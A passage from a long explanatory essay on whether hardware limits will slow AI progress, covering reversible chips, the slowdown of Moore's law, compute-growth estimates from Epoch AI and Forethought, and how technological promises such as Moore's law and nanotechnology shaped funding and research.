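If the voltage rises steadily over ten times RC, the circuit's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, charging wastes about a fifth of ½CV², the energy lost when the full voltage is applied at once. Lowering the voltage just as gradually returns most of the stored energy to the supply, which can use it for the next operation. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

A circuit can lower a voltage gently only if it still stores the information about whether that voltage is high or low. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) illustrates the problem with addition. If a computer keeps only the answer 4, the inputs could have been 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. A reversible adder also keeps one of the two inputs, which is enough to recover the other.

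Keeping every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. Bennett's 1973 method avoids this by running the calculation forward, copying the answer, and then running it backward to clear the intermediate results. This takes about twice as long and still needs a lot of memory during the calculation. In 1989, Bennett showed that clearing the results in stages greatly reduces the memory needed but takes some extra time.

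The hardware also has to run slowly. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, as saying that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so two chips at half speed do the same work as one at full speed for half the power. Few customers would make that trade at the prices Ho and colleagues give. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and its electricity for five years cost about $3,000, so a customer would spend $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500. The trade makes more sense if chips get much cheaper or a data center cannot get more power.

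Running an adiabatic chip more slowly eventually stops saving energy because leakage continues the whole time. According to Frank and Edwards, the best operating point is where leakage makes up half of the total power. In their preliminary calculations, adiabatic chips could do up to about 400 times as much computation as conventional ones for the same power, but this figure applies to chips using about a hundredth of a watt. Frank and Edwards hope to stack many such chips on top of one another.

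Real chips have saved much less. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, contains only simple circuits such as adders. In August 2025 tests, it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventional circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as the adder and 1.77 times as much as a plain set of capacitors, while simulations had predicted a factor of two. The chip ran at 500 megahertz, which is fast for this kind of circuit. However, ordinary AI chips improve their energy efficiency by a factor of 1.41 in a single year.

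*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Edinburgh chip with 16 artificial neurons that identifies which way an arrow points in images of 8 by 8 pixels. It was right more than 95 percent of the time and used between 2.1 and 6.8 times less energy than a simulated conventional equivalent. But it runs at only 1 megahertz, and the energy measurements focus on the supply that drives the neurons' connections.

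Researchers built the first prototypes of reversible chips in the 1990s. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. These chips show that a circuit can recover energy, and Vaire's does so at a useful speed, but nobody has yet shown savings large enough to justify the extra silicon.

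### More research for each doubling

Chipmakers have sustained Moore's law partly by hiring many more people. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money would pay for. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 7 percent a year.

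As with chess ratings, how researchers' productivity appears to change depends on the scale. Each researcher in 2014 accounted for well over a hundred thousand times as many transistors added to a chip as a researcher in 1971. But singularity forecasters extrapolate growth rates, so the growth rate per researcher is the right measure for their forecasts.

The figures imply that each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, the first doubling would have taken a little over two years, and each later one would have taken 15 percent longer than the last. Ten doublings would have taken more than forty years instead of twenty. Moore's law therefore depended on a chip market that grew fast enough to pay for the extra research. The estimate may somewhat overstate the decline in research productivity, since companies also spent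 research money on things other than density, such as lower power use and new products.

### Predictions of the end

Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In 1999, Paul Packan of Intel warned in Science that transistors would soon run into problems with "no known solutions". Frank (2004) argued in a talk called *Reversible Computing* that leakage would eventually cancel the benefits of smaller transistors and halt scaling "for all practical purposes". Industry planners of the early 2000s expected leakage to use more power than switching by the end of the decade. By 2014, one study put leakage at less than 2 percent of a processor's energy use.

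Frank's slides had already listed some of the solutions, including insulating materials that could be thicker without weakening the transistor. Intel began using one, based on hafnium, in 2007, and transistors with upright fins followed in 2011. Ho and colleagues also cite a prediction that the technology of 2005 could never do more than about 10 billion high-precision operations a second per watt. The Frontier supercomputer does 52 billion, though its transistors have a different shape and use different materials.

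The industry's 2016 roadmap forecast that the smallest parts of a transistor would stop shrinking around 2021. That forecast has held up fairly well. The spacing between the controlling electrodes of neighboring transistors is now about 48 nanometers, and planners expect it to be 38 nanometers in 2037. They are relying on stacking to raise density further.

Engineers have overcome so many obstacles to raising transistor density that a newly discovered one is weak evidence that density will stop rising. But their solutions mostly helped density, and none brought back the steadily falling voltage that had made chips faster without making them hotter. The forecasters most wrong about this were the optimists who had expected 10-gigahertz processors.

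### Density, cost and efficiency in 2026

Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors were also cheaper and more efficient. In 2026, density is still rising, but efficiency for any given kind of arithmetic is rising more slowly, and the cost per transistor has roughly stopped falling.

*We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) describes an experimental IBM chip, announced in June, that stacks transistors on top of each other. The chip fits nearly 100 billion transistors into the area of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the chip IBM showed in 2021, and is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient. IBM expects the technology could reach the market within about five years. Density therefore almost doubled in five years, whereas Moore's law would have given a nearly sixfold increase.

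Commercial AI chips seem to have kept up their growth in transistor count partly by using more dies. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 had four years earlier, a doubling about every two years. But Rubin has two main dies where the H100 had one, so the number per die has only about doubled in four years.

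Cost is harder to measure because chipmakers keep their prices secret. TSMC advertises about 15 percent more density for its 2-nanometer process than for its latest 3-nanometer one. Press reports of the price increase for a finished wafer range from about 10 to 50 percent. Based on these figures, a transistor would cost anywhere from slightly less to 30 percent more, whereas its cost used to fall by nearly half with each generation.

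Yet a dollar still buys more and more computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The average rate is a little slower than the sixteen-month doubling that Kurzweil counted from 2005, but close enough that the trend he cares about has not broken.

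If transistors are hardly getting cheaper, gains in performance per dollar must come largely from how designers use them and what manufacturers charge. Much of the gain has come from specialized circuits and from using numbers with fewer bits. Reducing the bits further can't help for much longer, because designers have already gone from 16 bits to 4 and can halve that only twice more before reaching a single bit.

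## Whether hardware limits would stop rapid AI progress

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, concludes from the slowdown in chips that AI progress must soon slow too. He knows the hardware well and has developed popular methods for running AI models with fewer bits per number. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he also argues that there will be no artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, partly because it would have to do physical work and training data for robots cost too much. His argument about chips does not depend on the one about robots.

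### Dettmers's argument and Fu's reply

Dettmers starts from the principle that computation is physical. A processor has to bring distant information to one place and combine it. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient but help much less with the transport. A processor's small and large caches, for example, use the same memory technology, but the large ones are slower because data have to travel farther. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily make a chip capable of 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, but memory could not supply data fast enough to sustain that rate.

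By his account, GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as matrix-multiplying circuits, faster memory, and number formats of 16, 8 and then 4 bits. His own research on number formats suggests that any further change will trade memory against speed. Engineers can still organize whole racks of chips better, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

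Like Thorstad, Dettmers holds that steady performance gains require exponentially more computing. Better GPUs used to supply the extra computing. Without further GPU improvements, costs have to grow exponentially, so in December 2025 Dettmers gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, large training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and chips that answer users' requests often use less than 10 percent. Fu thinks better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the unused speed. He adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on old hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs came into use.

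Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a similar case in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He says designing the model, its low-level code and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take nearly seven twofold gains that do not overlap.

Fu's idle chips and Dettmers's memory bottleneck are largely the same problem. To multiply two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers, a chip does about 2n³ operations and moves about 6n² bytes, or n/3 operations per byte. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so if the matrices are less than about 900 numbers wide, its arithmetic circuits have to wait for memory. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* also finds that memory overhead is negligible for large matrices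 and grows as the matrices get smaller.

Producing text for a single user leaves more than 99 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle, because the chip multiplies each matrix by only one column of numbers, which takes about one operation per byte read from memory. Serving many users together recovers some of that capacity, since the chip can use each number several times after reading it. Recovering the rest would require faster memory.

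Using the chips at full capacity, instead of at Fu's figure of 20 percent, would make training only five times faster. At the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, that is less than fourteen months of progress.

Dettmers's claim that GPUs have stopped improving has held up poorly. SemiAnalysis compared a rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, with a well-tuned H100 system. In the best cases, the newer system performed 65 times as well on inference (running a finished model) with the same 8-bit numbers and 100 times as well with 4-bit numbers. Much of the gain comes from linking the chips more closely, which Dettmers had expected to help for another year or two.

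Training has improved less. According to NVIDIA, the peak speed of its Blackwell Ultra chips is three times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. But when 512 of these chips trained a standard test model with 4-bit numbers, they finished only 1.9 times as fast as an earlier 8-bit entry. Useful speed rose less than arithmetic speed, as Dettmers would expect.

Memory has kept up better than Dettmers's argument suggests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. Its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts more gains from specialized hardware, because different agents need very different amounts of memory for each operation. Even if specialized hardware is another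 feature that works only once, as Dettmers could argue, a series of such features can sustain growth for as long as engineers keep finding the next one, and his list already covers more than a decade.

### Where the growth in computing came from

The compute used to train a model depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading models has grown 4.17-fold a year since 2018, and it divides that growth among these three factors.

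| Factor | Growth per year | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The three factors multiply to 3.65 instead of 4.17 because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some models. Epoch AI also found that companies use about 10 percent more of their chips' peak speed each year, but it had data on only 22 models.

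A die now holds about twice as many transistors as four years ago, or about 1.2 times as many each year. This increase accounts for about half of the growth in chip speed and about a seventh of the growth in training compute. These shares are rough estimates because better transistors also save power, which lets companies run more of them.

Algorithms have contributed nearly as much to AI progress as growth in computing. The news site Aigazine reports an Epoch AI analysis in which training efficiency rose about 3.2-fold a year. Multiplied by the growth in computing, this means effective compute has grown about 13-fold a year. Transistor density accounts for only about 7 percent of that growth.

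The end of Moore's law would slow AI progress much less than some critics expected. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reasoned that if time limited AI companies more than money did, the computing they spent on language models would grow about as fast as GPU speed, which doubles every two years. That computing has instead doubled about every six months because companies also bought more chips and ran them longer. In the January 2026 lecture slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Stanford computer scientist Hennessy (2026) attributes the difference to more chips and more computing time, which require more power and money.

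Those sources of growth have limits too. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

If spending also stopped rising, most of the remaining growth would stop. Computing per dollar has recently improved by 49 percent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes between eleven and twelve years, compared with a little over three at the recent overall rate. Chips are still improving, but too slowly to sustain the current pace without ever larger budgets, and Dettmers's argument is much stronger in this form.

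### Forethought's estimate of the remaining room

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the British research organization Forethought, estimates how much effective compute could grow, setting aside regulation and other human constraints. The essay, which Forethought describes as a rough research note, estimates room for about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from better chips and 5 from making more chips, for a total of 23. Solar power collected in space would add another 9.

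For software, Forethought starts with an estimate that a person's brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a lifetime of learning. It guessed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10<sup>29</sup>. If each operation were equally useful in both, the brain would learn 100,000 times as efficiently as GPT-6, or 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study, their data could be better, and evolution probably did not find the best learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

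The comparison with the brain is uncertain. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2022, and fourfold annual growth since then puts the largest runs of 2026 at 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup>. That makes the gap 3 or 4 orders of magnitude, not 5. The figure for the brain could also be wrong by several orders of magnitude, as Vinge found at his 1992 workshop. The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are the weakest step, because nobody has observed a system that learns as broadly as a person with less computing.

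For chips, the first 2 orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency come from Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate for CMOS. Forethought reaches 6 orders of magnitude by assuming that one 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. At the Landauer limit, a chip could then perform 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, about three million times as many as a chip does today.

Ten erasures is too few for a conventional chip. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers the usual way creates 64 intermediate bits before the chip adds them up, and an ordinary circuit erases them all. Ho and colleagues' most favorable figures imply about 120 switches for an operation of this kind, each using ten times the Landauer limit. That leaves room for about 4.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, compared with Forethought's 6.5. That higher figure depends on something close to reversible computing, which Forethought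 treats as a possible extra.

For chip production, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. It then allowed for a further 3,000-fold increase from solar power on Earth, for a total increase of 300,000-fold, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the energy the Sun emits would provide about a billion times more.

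Three thousand times humanity's present energy use is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Ordinary solar panels turn only about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity, so covering all the land and oceans with them would not be enough. Covering 1 percent of the planet, an area about half the size of the Sahara, would supply roughly ten times present energy use. Together with the hundredfold larger share for AI, that would increase the energy available to AI by 3 orders of magnitude.

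A much more cautious estimate would assume that software gets no more efficient than the brain, chips remain CMOS and only 1 percent of the planet is covered. That leaves about 3 orders of magnitude for software, 2 for chips and 3 for production, or 8 in total. This is still a hundred-million-fold increase, so physical limits give no reason to expect AI progress to stop in 2027. But growth of 13-fold a year would use it up in about seven years, and would use up Forethought's own 23 orders of magnitude in about twenty.

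### What runs short first

Growth in AI computing power appears to have slowed but is still very fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect the wait for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

Of the possible hardware limits, many forecasters worried most about power. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Over the same period, Epoch AI finds, the record computing capacity has doubled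 every seven months. The difference implies that computing per watt grew by about 40 percent a year, which matches the measured growth in chip efficiency.

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction and expected more than 50 gigawatts to open in 2027. Some of that capacity will serve purposes other than AI, but it is about five times the power all AI chips needed at the start of 2026. SemiAnalysis therefore suggested that the shortage could move from power to chips.

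Making more AI chips requires high-bandwidth memory as well as processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of that memory. By late 2025 SK Hynix had sold its entire memory output for 2026. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much silicon per byte as ordinary memory, so AI companies compete with phone and laptop makers for factory space, and new factories take years to build.

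Supply can still jump when manufacturers have planned for it. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The new chips were also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled from one quarter to the next.

AI companies can also take a larger share of the existing supply. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, out of 16 million in operation worldwide. If their computing grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, the three companies would be using the entire supply in about three years.

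In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. It expected the shortage to be worst for agents, which work through very long texts. It also expected prices for the best models to rise, while ordinary users switch to smaller models that quickly catch up with today's best.

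Money is the constraint whose timing is easiest to predict. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending has been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, Anthropic alone would be spending about $160 billion a year by late 2027, $640 billion by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029. The last figure is around 8 percent of US GDP. Spending growth will have to slow before then unless AI increases economic output enormously.

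Very large training runs also face communication delays. A model learns in steps, processing a batch of data and adjusting its weights before starting the next batch. Adding chips allows larger batches, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns in each step. Further training then requires more steps in sequence, and each takes time because signals have to pass through every layer and between chips. If a step takes two seconds, a three-month run has time for fewer than four million steps, however many chips it uses.

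An Epoch AI study, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, found that three-month training runs above 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations were infeasible with 2024 technology. If training runs grow fourfold a year, companies would reach that size within about two years, although nine-month runs and faster links between chips would raise the limit. Latency imposes a harder limit, which Epoch AI puts between 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>32</sup> operations. Companies would not reach it until the 2030s at the same growth rate.

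In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the bottlenecks to scaling and judged each unlikely to stop scaling before 2030. That is plausible for power and communication, but the current growth in spending is much harder to sustain that long.

### Whether software could speed up on its own

If hardware growth slows, rapid AI progress would depend on software. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI improving its own software fast enough that progress keeps accelerating without better chips. On fixed hardware, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would keep accelerating only if this research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

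Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If effort grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time, so if the first took two months, software would improve by 12 orders of magnitude in about eighteen months. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer, and with the same two-month start, the first ten would take about nine years. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, whose work Forethought uses, considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so their range includes both outcomes.

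Dettmers thinks the need for exponentially growing resources also rules out runaway progress. He writes that superintelligence would be "filling gaps in capability, not extending the frontier". His premise does not establish that, because resources do grow exponentially in a software explosion, as better software multiplies the number of AI researchers. Whether the resources grow fast enough depends on r, which he does not estimate.

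A better objection is that AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on research labor L and computing K, both starting at 1. If neither can easily replace the other, progress might follow 2LK/(L + K), and a million times as much labor on fixed hardware would not quite double the pace. If they substitute more easily and progress follows √(LK), the same increase in labor would speed it up a thousandfold.

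In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labor can replace computing, using a decade of data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, labor could readily replace computing. In another, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models, it hardly could. The data are not enough to determine which version is right because they cover only a few companies, which were adding researchers and chips at the same time.

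Research on past algorithms somewhat supports the second version. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the improvements made since 2012 on small models and could explain only a small part of the efficiency gain that others had reported. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so researchers limited to small experiments might have missed how valuable it was. On fixed hardware, AI researchers could have the same problem, though they might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

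Dettmers's own work shows how much can be done with little hardware. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes improving a small open model that solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. The model often got function names slightly wrong. Replacing these with the nearest real name raised its score to 7 percent, and repairing unfinished commands raised it to 14. Further changes brought it to 24 percent, close to the 25 percent that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored at the time. Later, his team of five used 32 GPUs to develop a cheap way to train coding agents.

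These gains did not require large experiments, but they depended on large models that others had already paid to train. Dettmers found the small model's mistakes by studying how the best models worked, and his team used another company's larger model to generate the training data. This is good evidence that small-scale research can help small models catch up, and weaker evidence that it can improve the best models.

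AI already helps with some of the work that would drive a software explosion. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that agents were now useful even for writing kernels, the low-level programs that control how a GPU does its calculations. AI is well suited to writing kernels because a computer can quickly check whether a new one is correct and faster. But the possible speedup is limited, because even the best kernel can't exceed the chip's maximum speed.

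Data on how companies use computing supports both sides of the argument. The Epoch Brief reports that the final training runs of new models account for a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. Most of the rest must go to experiments and other development work, so research at the leading companies uses a great deal of computing. But AI that chose experiments better could also save much of that computing without any new chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a database that separates computing for research, training and inference at five leading developers. If research computing grows more slowly over the next few years while algorithms improve faster, that would be the first direct evidence for a software explosion.

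## How promises about technology help to bring it about

AI computing can keep growing at its recent pace only if budgets grow too, and people set budgets according to what they expect a technology to do. The central finding of the sociology of expectations is that statements about the future influence what people do now. Such a statement can win a grant, draw students into a field or prompt a rival to start a competing project.

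The philosopher J. L. Austin called speech of this kind performative. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Belsunces, in *Sociotechnical Fictions*, traces how later scholars applied the idea to economic theories and then to technology. The sociologist Robert Merton had described the best-known case in 1948, calling it a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough depositors believe a false rumor that their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Forecasts about technology are harder to fulfill, because somebody also has to make the technology work.

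### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, a Dutch doctoral thesis, argued that people convert promises into requirements. He and his supervisor, Arie Rip, later worked through the example of membranes, thin filters that let some molecules pass and hold others back. Engineers had long used them for separate jobs, such as desalting water and cleaning the blood of kidney patients. Promoters then began to speak of a single "membrane technology" with a great future. The promise-requirement cycle runs roughly like this:

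1. Promoters make a promise, and others accept it because it offers to solve a problem they already care about, such as dirty wastewater.
2. The promise becomes an agenda. Ministries and companies list membranes as a priority and set money aside.
3. The agenda turns into requirements. A membrane for wastewater must not clog, so researchers who took the money now have to work on clogging.
4. The money protects the researchers for a few years while they have nothing to sell. If they produce something convincing, even if it is much less than they promised, they can make a new promise and start again.

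By the third step, researchers must deliver something they could once have ignored. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* that a successful promise makes the technology look necessary.

Governments feel more obliged to fund a promised technology when they fear falling behind. Suppose joining a research race costs a country $1 billion, and staying out will cost it $20 billion if the technology works and its rivals have it. Joining then makes sense whenever the chance of success is above 5 percent. If no rival joins, the country doesn't face that loss. Each government that spends therefore gives the others a reason to spend, although the technology has not become any more likely to work.

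Van Lente's example of a race was high-definition television. In 1986 European governments refused to accept a Japanese system as the world standard, and European companies developed a competing one with public money. Both were analog. An American company proposed an all-digital system in 1990, and Europe gave up on its own in 1993. Viewers got high-definition television, but much of the money had gone into a version that nobody uses now.

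Researchers know they are taking part in this. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly before the present boom. They worried that hype would harm their work by raising hopes they could not meet, but many admitted that they often exaggerated slightly to secure funds.

### Who doubts a technology least

In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed the field and defined expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". They argued that shared expectations help scientists, companies and ministries coordinate when they have little else in common. They also stressed that people forget. A failed promise looks naive in hindsight, and the next one seems to come from a more sensible generation.

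The review also discussed an observation by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, about who believes in a technology. In his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie found that the engineers who built and tested the systems had doubts because they knew where the errors came from. Outsiders who opposed the missiles, or who preferred bombers, doubted them even more. The most confident people were committed to the program and used its results but did not produce them. On a graph of doubt against distance from the laboratory, this middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

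The trough fits parts of the nanotechnology dispute well. Moriarty, whose research involved moving molecules, doubted that a nanofactory could make almost anything, while some members of Congress expected a revolution. Drexler fits badly, because he knew the designs better than anyone and was still confident. He would fit better if distance meant distance from experiments, since he worked on paper. But if a scholar can choose the measure after seeing who was confident, the trough will fit every case. The heads of AI laboratories pose the same difficulty, since they are close to the research and also have to raise money for it.

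### Moore's law as a schedule

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that people made true. A passage in *Getting New Technologies Together* (1998), edited by Disco and van der Meulen, argues that the law held because companies, scientists and governments judged themselves and one another by it and worked toward the values it predicted, and that the technical procedures for making chips cannot explain the law's success.

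Chipmakers had a practical reason to do this. A chip factory needs printing machines, lenses, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools from many suppliers, some of whom need a decade to develop a product. A lens that can print finer lines is useless if no coating can record them. Suppliers need to finish at about the same time, because an early product has no customers and a late one delays everyone else. They all benefit from knowing how fine the lines will be in a given year.

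*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) uses archives and interviews to show that Gordon Moore and his associates deliberately promoted Moore's law. Intel could stay on schedule only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his associates urged the whole industry to follow the law. They also established the industry's roadmaps. The American trade association published the first national roadmap in the early 1990s, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. The roadmaps covered about the next fifteen years and gave target values for each generation of chips. The international ones marked a target in red if nobody knew how to meet it, which showed suppliers and researchers which problems to work on.

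The schedule led companies to move faster than it specified. The 1994 roadmap scheduled chips with lines 0.18 micrometers wide for 2001, but the 1997 edition moved them up to 1999, and Intel sold such chips that year. Companies had expected their rivals to meet the published date, so they tried to beat it. This supports the idea that the forecast changed behavior, but it also shows that the dates in a roadmap did not determine when chips arrived.

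The history before the roadmaps fits poorly with the view that Moore's law was self-fulfilling. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, quotes Moore as saying of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Yet the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about as fast as he predicted in 1965. If nobody used his forecast, it cannot have caused this growth.

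Mollick also finds that the law looks more accurate than it was. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he left out those that fell well short of what manufacturers could have made. Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with him, reprinted the chart for a wider public in 1977 without that qualification. Writers have also used the name "Moore's law" for doubling every year, every eighteen months and every two years, which over twenty years give increases of a millionfold, 10,000-fold and 1,000-fold respectively. At the original rate of doubling every year, a chip in 2005 would have had about 70 trillion components, whereas the largest had about a billion.

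The pace did become steadier. Mollick found that density doubled about every 26 months across 43 memory chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. He attributes much of this steadier growth to foreign competition, which increased after the industry had settled on a few standard products and processes. The trend began more than a decade before the first roadmap appeared, so the roadmaps may have helped sustain it but did not start it.

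IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* gives two opposing explanations of the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is inherent in the materials, so people could do little to change its speed. The historian David Brock compares it to a law passed by Congress, and says the leading companies agreed to maintain it because it helped them coordinate. Moore leaned toward Brock's view. Van Gerven writes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore grew more comfortable with the name as the law came to almost drive the industry instead of just recording its progress.

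Other technologies give Kelly some support. Van Gerven points out that the costs of solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also fallen exponentially. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues examined 62 technologies, including many ordinary chemicals, and found that an exponential decline in cost described them fairly well, though at very different rates. Most of these technologies had no famous law that companies could try to meet. Brock's account is therefore a poor explanation of why chips got cheaper exponentially, though it explains well why so many companies kept the same pace for so long.

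### What a target cannot do

The chip industry's roadmaps were close to an experiment on whether targets help to bring technology about. They forecast both denser chips and much faster clocks. The same companies read both forecasts, which had equal authority. Density kept rising for many years, but heat stopped clock speeds at less than half the planned 10 gigahertz.

A shared target can guide and fund engineers' search for a solution, but the search succeeds only if a solution exists. Intel learned this with the generation of chips it called 10-nanometer, for which it aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, more than the usual doubling. The chips were due in 2016, but Intel could not make enough working ones until 2019. Its chief executive at the time, Bob Swan, blamed a target that had become more ambitious just as the work was getting harder.

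### How nanotechnology got its money

The promise of molecular manufacturing brought money into nanotechnology, but most of it went to people who did not intend to deliver what was promised. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise manufacturing, and Drexler made it famous in the 1980s as the name for molecular manufacturing. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper 2003) describes how the word then acquired a second meaning, the study and use of any material with useful properties at the scale of nanometers, which included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

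President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Lane and Kalil (2005), who had both worked on science policy in the Clinton White House, report that Clinton's budget proposed raising federal spending in the field from $270 million to $495 million in a year. Congress approved $422 million. According to Keiper, a White House official told Scientific American that winning more money takes "new, exciting, cutting-edge, at-the-frontier things". The program's early plan, quoted on the software entrepreneur John Walker's website, Fourmilab, described working "atom by atom, to create large structures", which sounds very much like Drexler.

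Less than three months after Clinton's speech, Wired magazine published a long warning by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 had set Joy thinking about the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He feared that self-copying machines could destroy all life, as in Drexler's gray goo scenario, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research. Nanotechnology now frightened people because of the same vision that had made it exciting. Keiper reports that researchers feared such talk would make their own modest work seem fantastic or hazardous.

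Joy added to an existing hostility to Drexler. Smalley had told Congress in 1999 that Drexler's version of nanotechnology would always remain a fantasy. Scientists who thought molecular manufacturing impossible already had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler, and Joy gave them a political one as well.

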